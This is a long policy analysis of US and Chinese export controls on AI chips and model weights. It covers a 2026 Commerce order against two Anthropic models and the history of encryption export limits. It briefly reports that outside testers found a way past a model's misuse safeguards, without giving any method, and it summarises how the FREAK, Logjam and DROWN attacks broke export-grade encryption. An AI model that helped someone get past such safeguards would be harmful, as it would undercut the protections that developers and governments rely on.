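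BIS could have limited the total operations that a data center sells to Chinese companies over a year, rather than capacity. The Diffusion Rule had already used total computation to decide which AI models it covered, setting the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). But an exporter has to know whether it needs a license before it ships the chips. A limit on capacity is easier to check at that stage, when nobody can yet count the operations, so the awkward fit is not proof of lock-in.

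Chinese companies could also find a way around the threshold, because it applies to each data center, or to several that work as a unit. A company could in principle rent just under 12,000,000 TPP from each of five unconnected operators. It would have difficulty training one model across all five, but could run finished models on them without difficulty. If companies do this, BIS will have a good reason to extend the control again.

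The rule may become harder to reverse because some companies benefit from it. American cloud companies can bring chips into five growing markets without the license that their foreign competitors need, an advantage that Gayed recommended to investors. These American companies now have a reason to defend the license requirement even if the risk of diversion falls. It is too early to know whether they will, because the first monthly reporting cycle for their exemption began only on December 1, 2026, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

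## How AI models came under export control

Controls on chips limit who can train a powerful AI model, but they do not stop its developer from sending the finished model abroad or letting foreigners use it over the internet. The United States has tried twice to control models directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control-list entry for the weights of very large models, which it never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from all foreigners, and lifted the order 18 days later. China published a draft of its own controls in October 2026.

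### The first entry for model weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model with enough computing power, so a developer that sends a copy abroad loses control of it. ECCN 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule and Call for Comments* explains. About 29,000 H200 chips could do that much computation in 100 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. President Biden had already used the same 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to decide which developers had to report on their models to the government.

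Exporters would have needed a license to send the weights to any country. BIS would usually have refused it unless the weights were going to one of 18 favored places, including Japan, Taiwan and much of Western Europe, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The table shows how the entry would have applied to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and more capable than any published model.

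| What a US developer wants to do | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights online | Not covered |
| Store the weights in its own secure data center in India | License exception available |
| Send the weights to an Indian company | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Let an Indian company use the model over the internet | Not covered, because the weights stay on the developer's servers |

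The entry also left out closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to make that comparison. The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s had needed a new decision each time the market caught up with them, but this control would have narrowed as open models improved, including those published by Chinese companies.

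BIS used its chip classifications to extend its control on model weights abroad. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights produced outside the United States fell under US law if they were produced on computers containing chips in 3A090 or related entries. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Brazil would have needed a US license to send the weights to Argentina, even if no American had worked on the model. The rule also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions. The chip classifications thus determined which foreign models the United States could control, but BIS had few alternatives, since the chips might be such a model's only connection to the United States.

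The rule distinguished between using a model and possessing it. Its guidelines for approved data centers abroad allowed access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving its weights. The main danger was theft, so the guidelines required operators to restrict a connection to a narrow, well-defined API if somebody could copy out the weights within six months at the connection's normal speed. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second.

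*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the entry largely symbolic because of its exemptions. It gives less weight to the threshold, which it puts at roughly twice the training computation of the most advanced models of the time. "Symbolic" fairly describes the entry's immediate effect, but narrow coverage can make sense if officials want to control the next generation of models without disrupting current products. BIS said it had excluded weaker closed models to limit the economic burden on their developers. BIS never enforced the entry, so nobody can tell how it would have worked in practice.

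The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the Diffusion Rule, so 4E091 was still on the control list when the department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Officials did not rely on that entry. It would not have let them stop people from using the models, which was their aim, because it covered copies of the weights.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not create a licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Officials would use the time to look for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity.

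Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public within days. The model was essentially a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations, and had given the government a preview of Fable 5. Testers at another company then reported a way past the safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to export or transfer either model, and the letter defined access by any foreign person as a transfer. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce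 Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic said the partners were US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable.

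On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic, which had worked with officials on those concerns instead of going to court, began restoring access worldwide.

### Did the government have the power?

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown:

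- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

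Whether these grounds are enough depends on what the government was controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the model.

Export law applies most easily to the weights, because they are a technology that people can copy and carry away. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never received the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the safeguards.

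A model's answers could also count as technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks might qualify. The order also covered answers that would not qualify, such as a poem translated for a user in France. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify any item that the two models were needed to develop, produce or use. The definition does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996.

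Controlling access had the most doubtful legal basis of the three, because it conflicted with BIS's older opinions that remote use is not an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The government could answer that a complete ban was a necessary precaution, because unreliable safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The legal argument for controlling all access therefore depended heavily on how well the safeguards worked.

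The weakness of the second ground, section 744.22, was that it concerns particular countries and users, and BIS had never used it to require a license for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts, though, that the models' reported capabilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued after its employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. The restrictions ended about a week after the suit became public, and no ruling on the merits is known. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it could recur and would again be over too quickly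 to litigate. That seems to fit this order, which lasted 18 days.

### The dispute over the facts

The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the safeguards could fail. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. On this account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

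Anthropic called the problem narrow and minor. It said that the government had known of the flaws before Fable 5 came out, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, posed the same problem. The company wrote on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in a statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Some evidence supports Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly welcomed the June order. This evidence does not prove that officials invented the security concern. They may have singled out Anthropic because it had refused to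 withdraw a model, which no other company is known to have done.

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such evaluations. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, because a letter does not require the review that a license application does. Since the Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its evaluation when it imposed the order, outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors. The order was soon lifted, but that does not settle the question either, since officials might have been satisfied with new safeguards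 or decided that the danger had been small.

### What outlasted the order

The executive order of June 2 had created the system of voluntary review ten days before the letter, but the letter changed what companies could expect if they declined to take part. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained at the same hearing that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

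OpenAI had already accepted a staged release. On June 26, at the government's request, it offered its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given officials. It called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the models' users. The order against Anthropic, still partly in force, gave OpenAI an obvious reason to agree. But OpenAI may also have agreed because of the executive order or its own security concerns, so the timing alone does not show that the threat of export controls was decisive.

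By early August the administration had completed its framework for voluntary reviews but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The framework left out open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on August 4 that they were considering adding these models.

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more direct than Kessler. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force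 and handles its relations with the companies.

These remarks suggest that officials value their power over exports partly as a way to get companies to cooperate, much as they had used chip licenses to obtain payments and other conditions. With models they had a more immediate reason to value it, because the government had no general power to stop an American company from releasing a model. An export order could stop a release as long as the company could not separate foreign users from American ones.

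Developers may become able to exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans. During the episode, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other companies to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality. If such controls work, a future order will do less damage at home, and officials will have less reason to hesitate before issuing one. This would be path dependence in Pierson's sense, with one order making the next easier. But BIS is not known to have restricted another model by letter since June, though such letters can stay private. Models' growing ability to find weaknesses in software could also lead to further orders, regardless of the June order.

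The legal theory behind the letter has not become a general rule. Just Security noted that such letters often lead to one, and Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could list dangerous models under 0Y521, a temporary category for items without their own entry, but the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and did not replace it with another entry for models. The rule also left the old opinions on remote access mostly intact, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that using a model is an export.

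BIS still limits very large models abroad by controlling chips. A Chinese company that used all 12,000,000 TPP that BIS allows in one data center without a license would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of peak speed. The administration thus dropped a classification for models and extended the older one for chips. This looks like path dependence, since officials returned to the definition they knew best. But chips are also easier to control than weights, which anyone can copy in a few hours and carry on a small drive.

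### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, four months after the order to Anthropic, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, lists 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries proposed to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

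The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents designed for national defense or critical infrastructure. They also cover AI that generates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned. The draft addresses the same kind of cyber risk that the US government cited for the June order, but it applies to types of technology and doesn't name a company.

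The draft would restrict a large model if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The draft also appears to contain a third test, based on training computation, with the same figure of 10²⁶ operations that BIS had used in 4E091.

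Limits on a model's size and on its training computation can cover different models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter used for each token of text. A model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If the same model used 100 billion, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the same total. A limit on computation could therefore miss the second model, even though a limit on parameters would restrict both from the start.

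The parameter limit has a weakness similar to that of the first US chip definition. A developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be just as useful. The capability test could still cover that model, but officials would have to decide what "world-leading" means, and the answer would change as foreign models improved.

If China keeps 10²⁶ in the final list, the figure will have outlasted both of the American federal policies that used it, since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. The definition would have spread between rival governments that had no legal reason to copy each other. This would not be strong evidence of lock-in, because a power of ten is a natural place to draw a line, and developers who already track their training computation for one government can report it to another with little extra work.

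China's proposed controls treat open release more cautiously than 4E091 did. They exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin reports that developers who publish models in the future would receive automatic permits. This may be as generous in practice as the American exemption, but the Chinese government could later attach conditions to the permits. BIS would have needed to change the classification itself to do the same.

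The list is still a draft. The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A separate duty to register exports has applied since October 16, however, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a technology on the draft list, a company has to register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. This applies when a company:

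- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign entity.

The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Exports still in progress on October 16 also count. Registration informs the government but does not require its permission, so a Chinese developer could still license a restricted model to a foreign company after registering the deal. The list does not expressly mention foreigners who use a model through an API.

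| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Unpublished weights | Two named models and access to them | Technology for large models, agents and other AI systems |
| Main test | 10²⁶ training operations | None stated publicly | 2 trillion parameters or world-leading capabilities, among others |
| Open release | Exempt | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Past releases exempt, automatic permits for later ones |
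| Status | Never enforced, removed November 2026 | In force June 12–30, 2026 | Draft, with registration required since October 16, 2026 |

The ministry said that China wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the draft as a response to Western governments' demands for control over their own key technologies. The June order may have contributed, but four months is a short time to prepare a list of 40 technologies, more than a third of them unrelated to AI. China also had its own reasons to act, because its companies had become leading developers of large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

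### Open weights and free speech

Both governments have so far mostly left models uncontrolled when their developers publish the weights. If the controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, this is a large gap, because anyone can obtain a published model.

Supporters of open weights think the gap is worth accepting. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership depends on whether AI spreads through the whole economy, and that open models help because anyone can inspect, modify and run them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes that a model running on a user's own device keeps working when the internet or a cloud service fails. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) expect China to gain influence as other countries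 adopt its open models, and recommend that the United States support its own open models and adjust its export controls.

The main argument on the other side is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove the built-in safeguards. Developers also do little of the testing that this risk seems to call for. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. This shows that developers released models without knowing much about the risks, but not that any of the models was dangerous.

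*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers may publish a model if they can show it is safe enough, and otherwise limit access to it. The main difficulty is that such a system would depend on reliable tests.

Even a strict control would probably only delay the spread of a capability. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after a developer first demonstrates it. As chips and algorithms improve, more groups find it worth acquiring. If a capability cost $100 million to reproduce and the price halved every year, it would cost about $3 million after five years. A delay can still be valuable if companies use it to fix weaknesses in their software, but a fixed threshold would become less useful every year. 4E091 allowed for this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, so the threshold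 would rise as open models improved.

In the United States, a control on open weights would also raise a constitutional question. A developer cannot publish a file on the internet for Americans only, so if it needed an export license for the weights, it would in effect need the government's permission to publish them at home. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. *The Open Weight Paradox* relates the problem to the argument that computer code is speech, which a federal appeals court accepted for encryption source code in the Bernstein case of the 1990s.

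Weights are less clearly speech than source code is. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, while nobody can read a list of 2 trillion numbers. A government lawyer could compare publishing weights to distributing a machine. Defenders of publication can reply that researchers do learn from weights, by examining how a model represents concepts or by changing parts of it to see what happens. They can add that a digital photograph is also a list of numbers that makes sense only with a computer.

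Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. For the same reason, a court might uphold a control on a model that could carry out cyberattacks. Much would depend on how closely the rule matched the danger. A rule covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would restrict harmless models too, so it would be harder to defend than one limited to models that had shown a specific dangerous capability in tests.

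No US court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. BIS avoided the question in 2025 by leaving published weights out of 4E091. The Anthropic order did not raise it directly either, since the company had never offered to publish the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's customers could have claimed a right to receive the models' answers, but that is a different argument and a weaker one for protecting open release.

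## Encryption: what remained after the controls were relaxed

The US government tried to control software exports long before it turned to AI models. Until the late 1990s, it limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, even though anyone with a copy of a program could duplicate it. It dropped most of those limits in January 2000, although the security concern behind them was as strong as ever. The case therefore helps show whether a government can escape an early classification, and what remains when it does.

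### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption turns text into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Armies and governments were its main users for most of its history, and the State Department kept it on the US Munitions List alongside weapons. A senior State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), explained that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States.

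A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad needed the same kind of license as an arms dealer. Weak encryption was much easier to get approved, so companies made "export" versions with short keys, typically 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In *DROWN* (2016), Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues tested 515 million keys per second on a $400 graphics card. At that speed, one card could try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes, but trying every 128-bit key would take roughly 2 × 10²² years.

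A second limit applied to public-key encryption, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. One common method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Export versions used 512-bit numbers, and researchers first factored one of that size in 1999.

Web servers had to serve both American and foreign customers, so engineers built the weak options into the shared protocols. SSL version 2, an early protocol for secure web connections, dates from 1995. Its export mode could create a 128-bit key and then send 88 bits of it unencrypted, which left only 40 bits secret. Its successors, SSL version 3 in 1996 and TLS 1.0 in 1999, also had export modes.

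### From the munitions list to retail sale

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) carried out the order that December. (The bureau took its present name, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in 2002.)

The transfer put a different department in charge of encryption but kept much of the special treatment. Posting encryption code on the internet could count as an export if foreigners could download it. The same source code needed a license on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Clinton's memorandum *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) also required officials to return encryption to the munitions list if Congress passed a new export statute and they could not maintain adequate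 controls under it.

By then Daniel Bernstein was suing the government. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, the department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export his academic paper, the source code or even his instructions in English.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. It reasoned in three steps:

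1. Cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it.
2. A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts accept only with strict safeguards.
3. The export rules lacked those safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but after a referral there was no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

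The government argued that it was regulating what code does, since code can control a computer. The judges answered that people also read source code, and that it is still protected as speech even though it has a practical function. They ruled only on source code and did not decide whether the compiled programs that companies sell were also protected.

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing could take place, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed the rules. Outside a few embargoed countries, companies could now export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, and retail products to governments too. The bureau still required a technical review of many products and some reports after export.

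The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) states that the rule decontrolled 56-bit products, 64-bit mass-market products and 512-bit key management. The rule also ended a deemed export requirement, so foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a license to work on encryption in the United States.

Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he considered the new rules too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of them, including one that affected researchers working together at conferences. The district judge ruled in July 2003 that Bernstein had no standing to sue (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

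Bernstein's best-known victory is therefore not a binding precedent. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Peter Junger, a law professor who brought a similar case, describes the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* as the leading one on computer programs as speech. Anyone claiming a free-speech right to publish model weights would have to start with that decision.

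### Why the government gave way

Of the reasons for relaxing the controls, internet commerce has the best support in government documents. The White House (1996) justified the transfer by the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and by the importance of the market to the American economy. The next big step was a policy of September 1998, which took effect that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). It favored buyers such as insurers, health organizations and online merchants, who needed strong encryption to do business over the internet.

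Foreign competition is harder to separate from market growth, because a growing market attracts foreign sellers. In his 1996 order, Clinton rejected competition as a sufficient reason to relax the controls, stating that exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products. Competition better explains a change in October 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration, in *Revisions to Encryption Items*, dropped a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. The EU had freed its own exporters to sell to the same eight countries that June.

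Key escrow was the government's attempt at a compromise. Companies could sell strong encryption as long as officials could obtain a copy of the key when the law allowed it. The Clinton administration proposed this in 1993 for the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls, but few people bought the chip. In 1996 the administration tried again with "key recovery", offering companies temporary permission to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop such systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the plan would create global surveillance without privacy safeguards, while export controls would still leave international communications vulnerable.

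Foreign customers also had reason to avoid products whose keys the US government could get. Once key recovery had failed, officials had to choose between allowing only weak encryption and allowing strong encryption that they might be unable to read. Commercial pressure explains their decision to allow strong encryption better than the failure of key recovery does.

Litigation probably had a narrower effect. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the *Bernstein* ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to rethink encryption policy. The January 2000 rule made an exception for publicly available source code, which addressed much of the case and helped the government avoid a rehearing it might have lost. But the government had begun to relax the controls well before the May 1999 ruling, which gave it no clear reason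 to ease controls on ordinary retail software.

None of these causes removed the original concern. Intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign messages, and better encryption made that harder. That constant security concern was not enough to keep the control in place. The munitions classification did not lock the government in either, despite decades of use. Companies lost more from the control as the internet grew, and few of them had a reason to defend it, unlike the beneficiaries of many regulations.

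### What stayed in the regulations

The US government relaxed the controls mostly by adding exceptions, and it kept encryption as a controlled category. Encryption still has its own part of the US control list, Category 5 Part 2, with entries such as 5A002 for hardware and 5D002 for software. Most companies rely on License Exception ENC or on separate terms for mass-market products, but they may still have to classify a product, submit it for review or file an annual report.

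At first, some of the remaining requirements fell on researchers. A 2002 announcement about Bernstein's lawsuit, posted to the Politech mailing list, complained that cryptographers had to send software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners. Later rules reduced the burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2010 rule, *Encryption Export Controls*, revised the exception and the mass-market terms and let companies export many less sensitive products without waiting for a review.

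Entry 5A002 also still covers encryption that uses symmetric keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits, the thresholds that the United States and its Wassenaar partners agreed on in 1998. Almost any phone or laptop now exceeds both, so regulators have to use exceptions, rather than these thresholds, to separate sensitive products from harmless ones.

The survival of these numerical limits looks like path dependence, but two ordinary explanations could also account for it. Changing the shared limits requires agreement among some 40 governments, which have little reason to negotiate over a rule that blocks few sales. The control category also gives US officials information about new encryption products and a legal basis for refusing the occasional sale to a foreign government or an embargoed country. The surviving limits are probably what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree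 path dependence, which involves no inefficiency, apart from some extra paperwork.

The encryption category now covers some AI hardware. A server that contains advanced AI chips may also encrypt data, and its encryption can place it in 5A002 rather than in an entry for computers. When BIS revised the chip controls in 2023, it left such servers in 5A002 and added a paragraph, 5A002.z, for encryption hardware that also meets the thresholds in 3A090. Exporters must satisfy both sets of rules, because an encryption exception does not by itself remove the license requirement for AI chips. Officials kept classifying these servers by their encryption even though they were mainly concerned about the AI chips, but adding a paragraph was also quicker than rewriting the order in which companies classify products.

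### Weak keys on the web fifteen years later

The export modes also survived in software, where officials could not remove them by repealing the rules. When a browser opens a secure connection, it lists the encryption methods it accepts and the server picks one. By 2015 modern browsers no longer listed export-grade methods, but many administrators left them enabled on servers for customers with older browsers, assuming that this did not harm anyone else.

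Three groups of researchers showed that it did:

- **FREAK (2015).** Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found that many browsers would accept a weak 512-bit RSA key they had not asked for. Somebody who controlled the network between browser and server could exploit this to impersonate the website. Breaking the key cost about $100.
- **Logjam (2015).** Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found a similar weakness in Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. The fault lay in the TLS protocol itself. Most affected servers shared the same few prime numbers, so an attacker could spend a week preparing for one prime and then break individual connections in about 70 seconds.
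- **DROWN (2016).** Aviram and colleagues used servers' support for SSL version 2 to decrypt recordings of modern connections. Rented computers could do this in under eight hours for $440, for about one in every thousand connections recorded.

All three groups measured the problem with ZMap, a program that contacts every public address on the older, IPv4 part of the internet. For FREAK, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) ran daily tests of every web server that answered. The Logjam researchers scanned in March 2015 and also checked the million most popular domains. The DROWN researchers scanned eight ports (the numbered channels a server listens on), one for web traffic and seven for email, and tried three kinds of connection on each. They checked this widely because a web server was also at risk if it shared a key with another server, such as an old mail server.

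The table gives the share of secure web servers that each attack threatened. "Trusted" servers are those whose certificates browsers accept.

| Attack | Date | All servers | Trusted servers | Million most popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 3, 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| FREAK | March 10, 2015 | 11.8% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Logjam | March 2015 | – | 3.4% or 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | Early 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |
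| DROWN | March 26, 2016 | 28% | 16% | 15% |

The Logjam paper gives two different figures for trusted servers. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports the later DROWN figures. Only 17 percent of web servers supported SSL version 2 themselves, and the other vulnerable servers were at risk because they shared keys with servers that did.

The fast drop in vulnerable servers after FREAK is less impressive than it looks, because a few companies fixed millions of servers at once by changing their settings. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, most of the affected sites seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host copies of other firms' websites. The share of popular domains at risk barely moved that week. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission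 were among those still accepting the weak keys on March 10. A year later, 1.8 percent of trusted servers still accepted them. Shadowserver's *SSL FREAK Report*, whose description dates from 2024, continues to list such machines, with a default severity of "low".

This is stronger evidence of path dependence than the control list offers, because the legal reason for export-grade encryption had disappeared 15 years earlier. The weak options even spread after the rules changed. Adrian and colleagues traced the most common 512-bit prime to Apache, a popular web server program, whose developers had added it in 2005 to support an old standard that other people's software still included. David thought this kind of compatibility could lock in a technology.

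Leaving the export modes enabled was partly an avoidable mistake. The designers of TLS 1.1 dropped these modes in 2006, and administrators could usually switch them off by changing a setting. But most administrators did not know that the old modes endangered modern users, and many acted quickly once they learned of it. Before 2015, their choice was therefore closer to second-degree path dependence, in which people could not easily have foreseen the bad outcome.

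Export controls were only one cause of these vulnerabilities. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the restrictions earlier, which is plausible because without export keys there would have been no weak key to accept. The argument applies less to DROWN, because one version of that attack relied on programming errors in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and did not need export-grade encryption. About 26 percent of web servers were vulnerable to the versions that used those errors. Another OpenSSL error let outsiders use export modes that an administrator had disabled.

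### How far the comparison with AI goes

Model weights resemble encryption software in that anyone who has a copy can make more, but the first copy is much harder to produce. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and a foreign mathematician with an ordinary computer could have done similar work. Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. The government can therefore slow foreign developers by controlling hardware, an option it never had with encryption. Hardware controls become less effective once somebody publishes a comparable model, because a foreign user can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

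The A800 and the H20 were in a sense export-grade chips, since Nvidia limited them to satisfy US rules. But selling slower chips in China does not make the faster ones used in the United States less secure. The weakness in export-grade encryption was meant for foreigners but reached Americans because encryption has to work at both ends of a connection. A closer parallel would be a rule requiring chip companies to build remote tracking or a shut-off switch into their products. If they put the feature into every chip, American buyers would have it too, and it would stay in the hardware after the rule ended.

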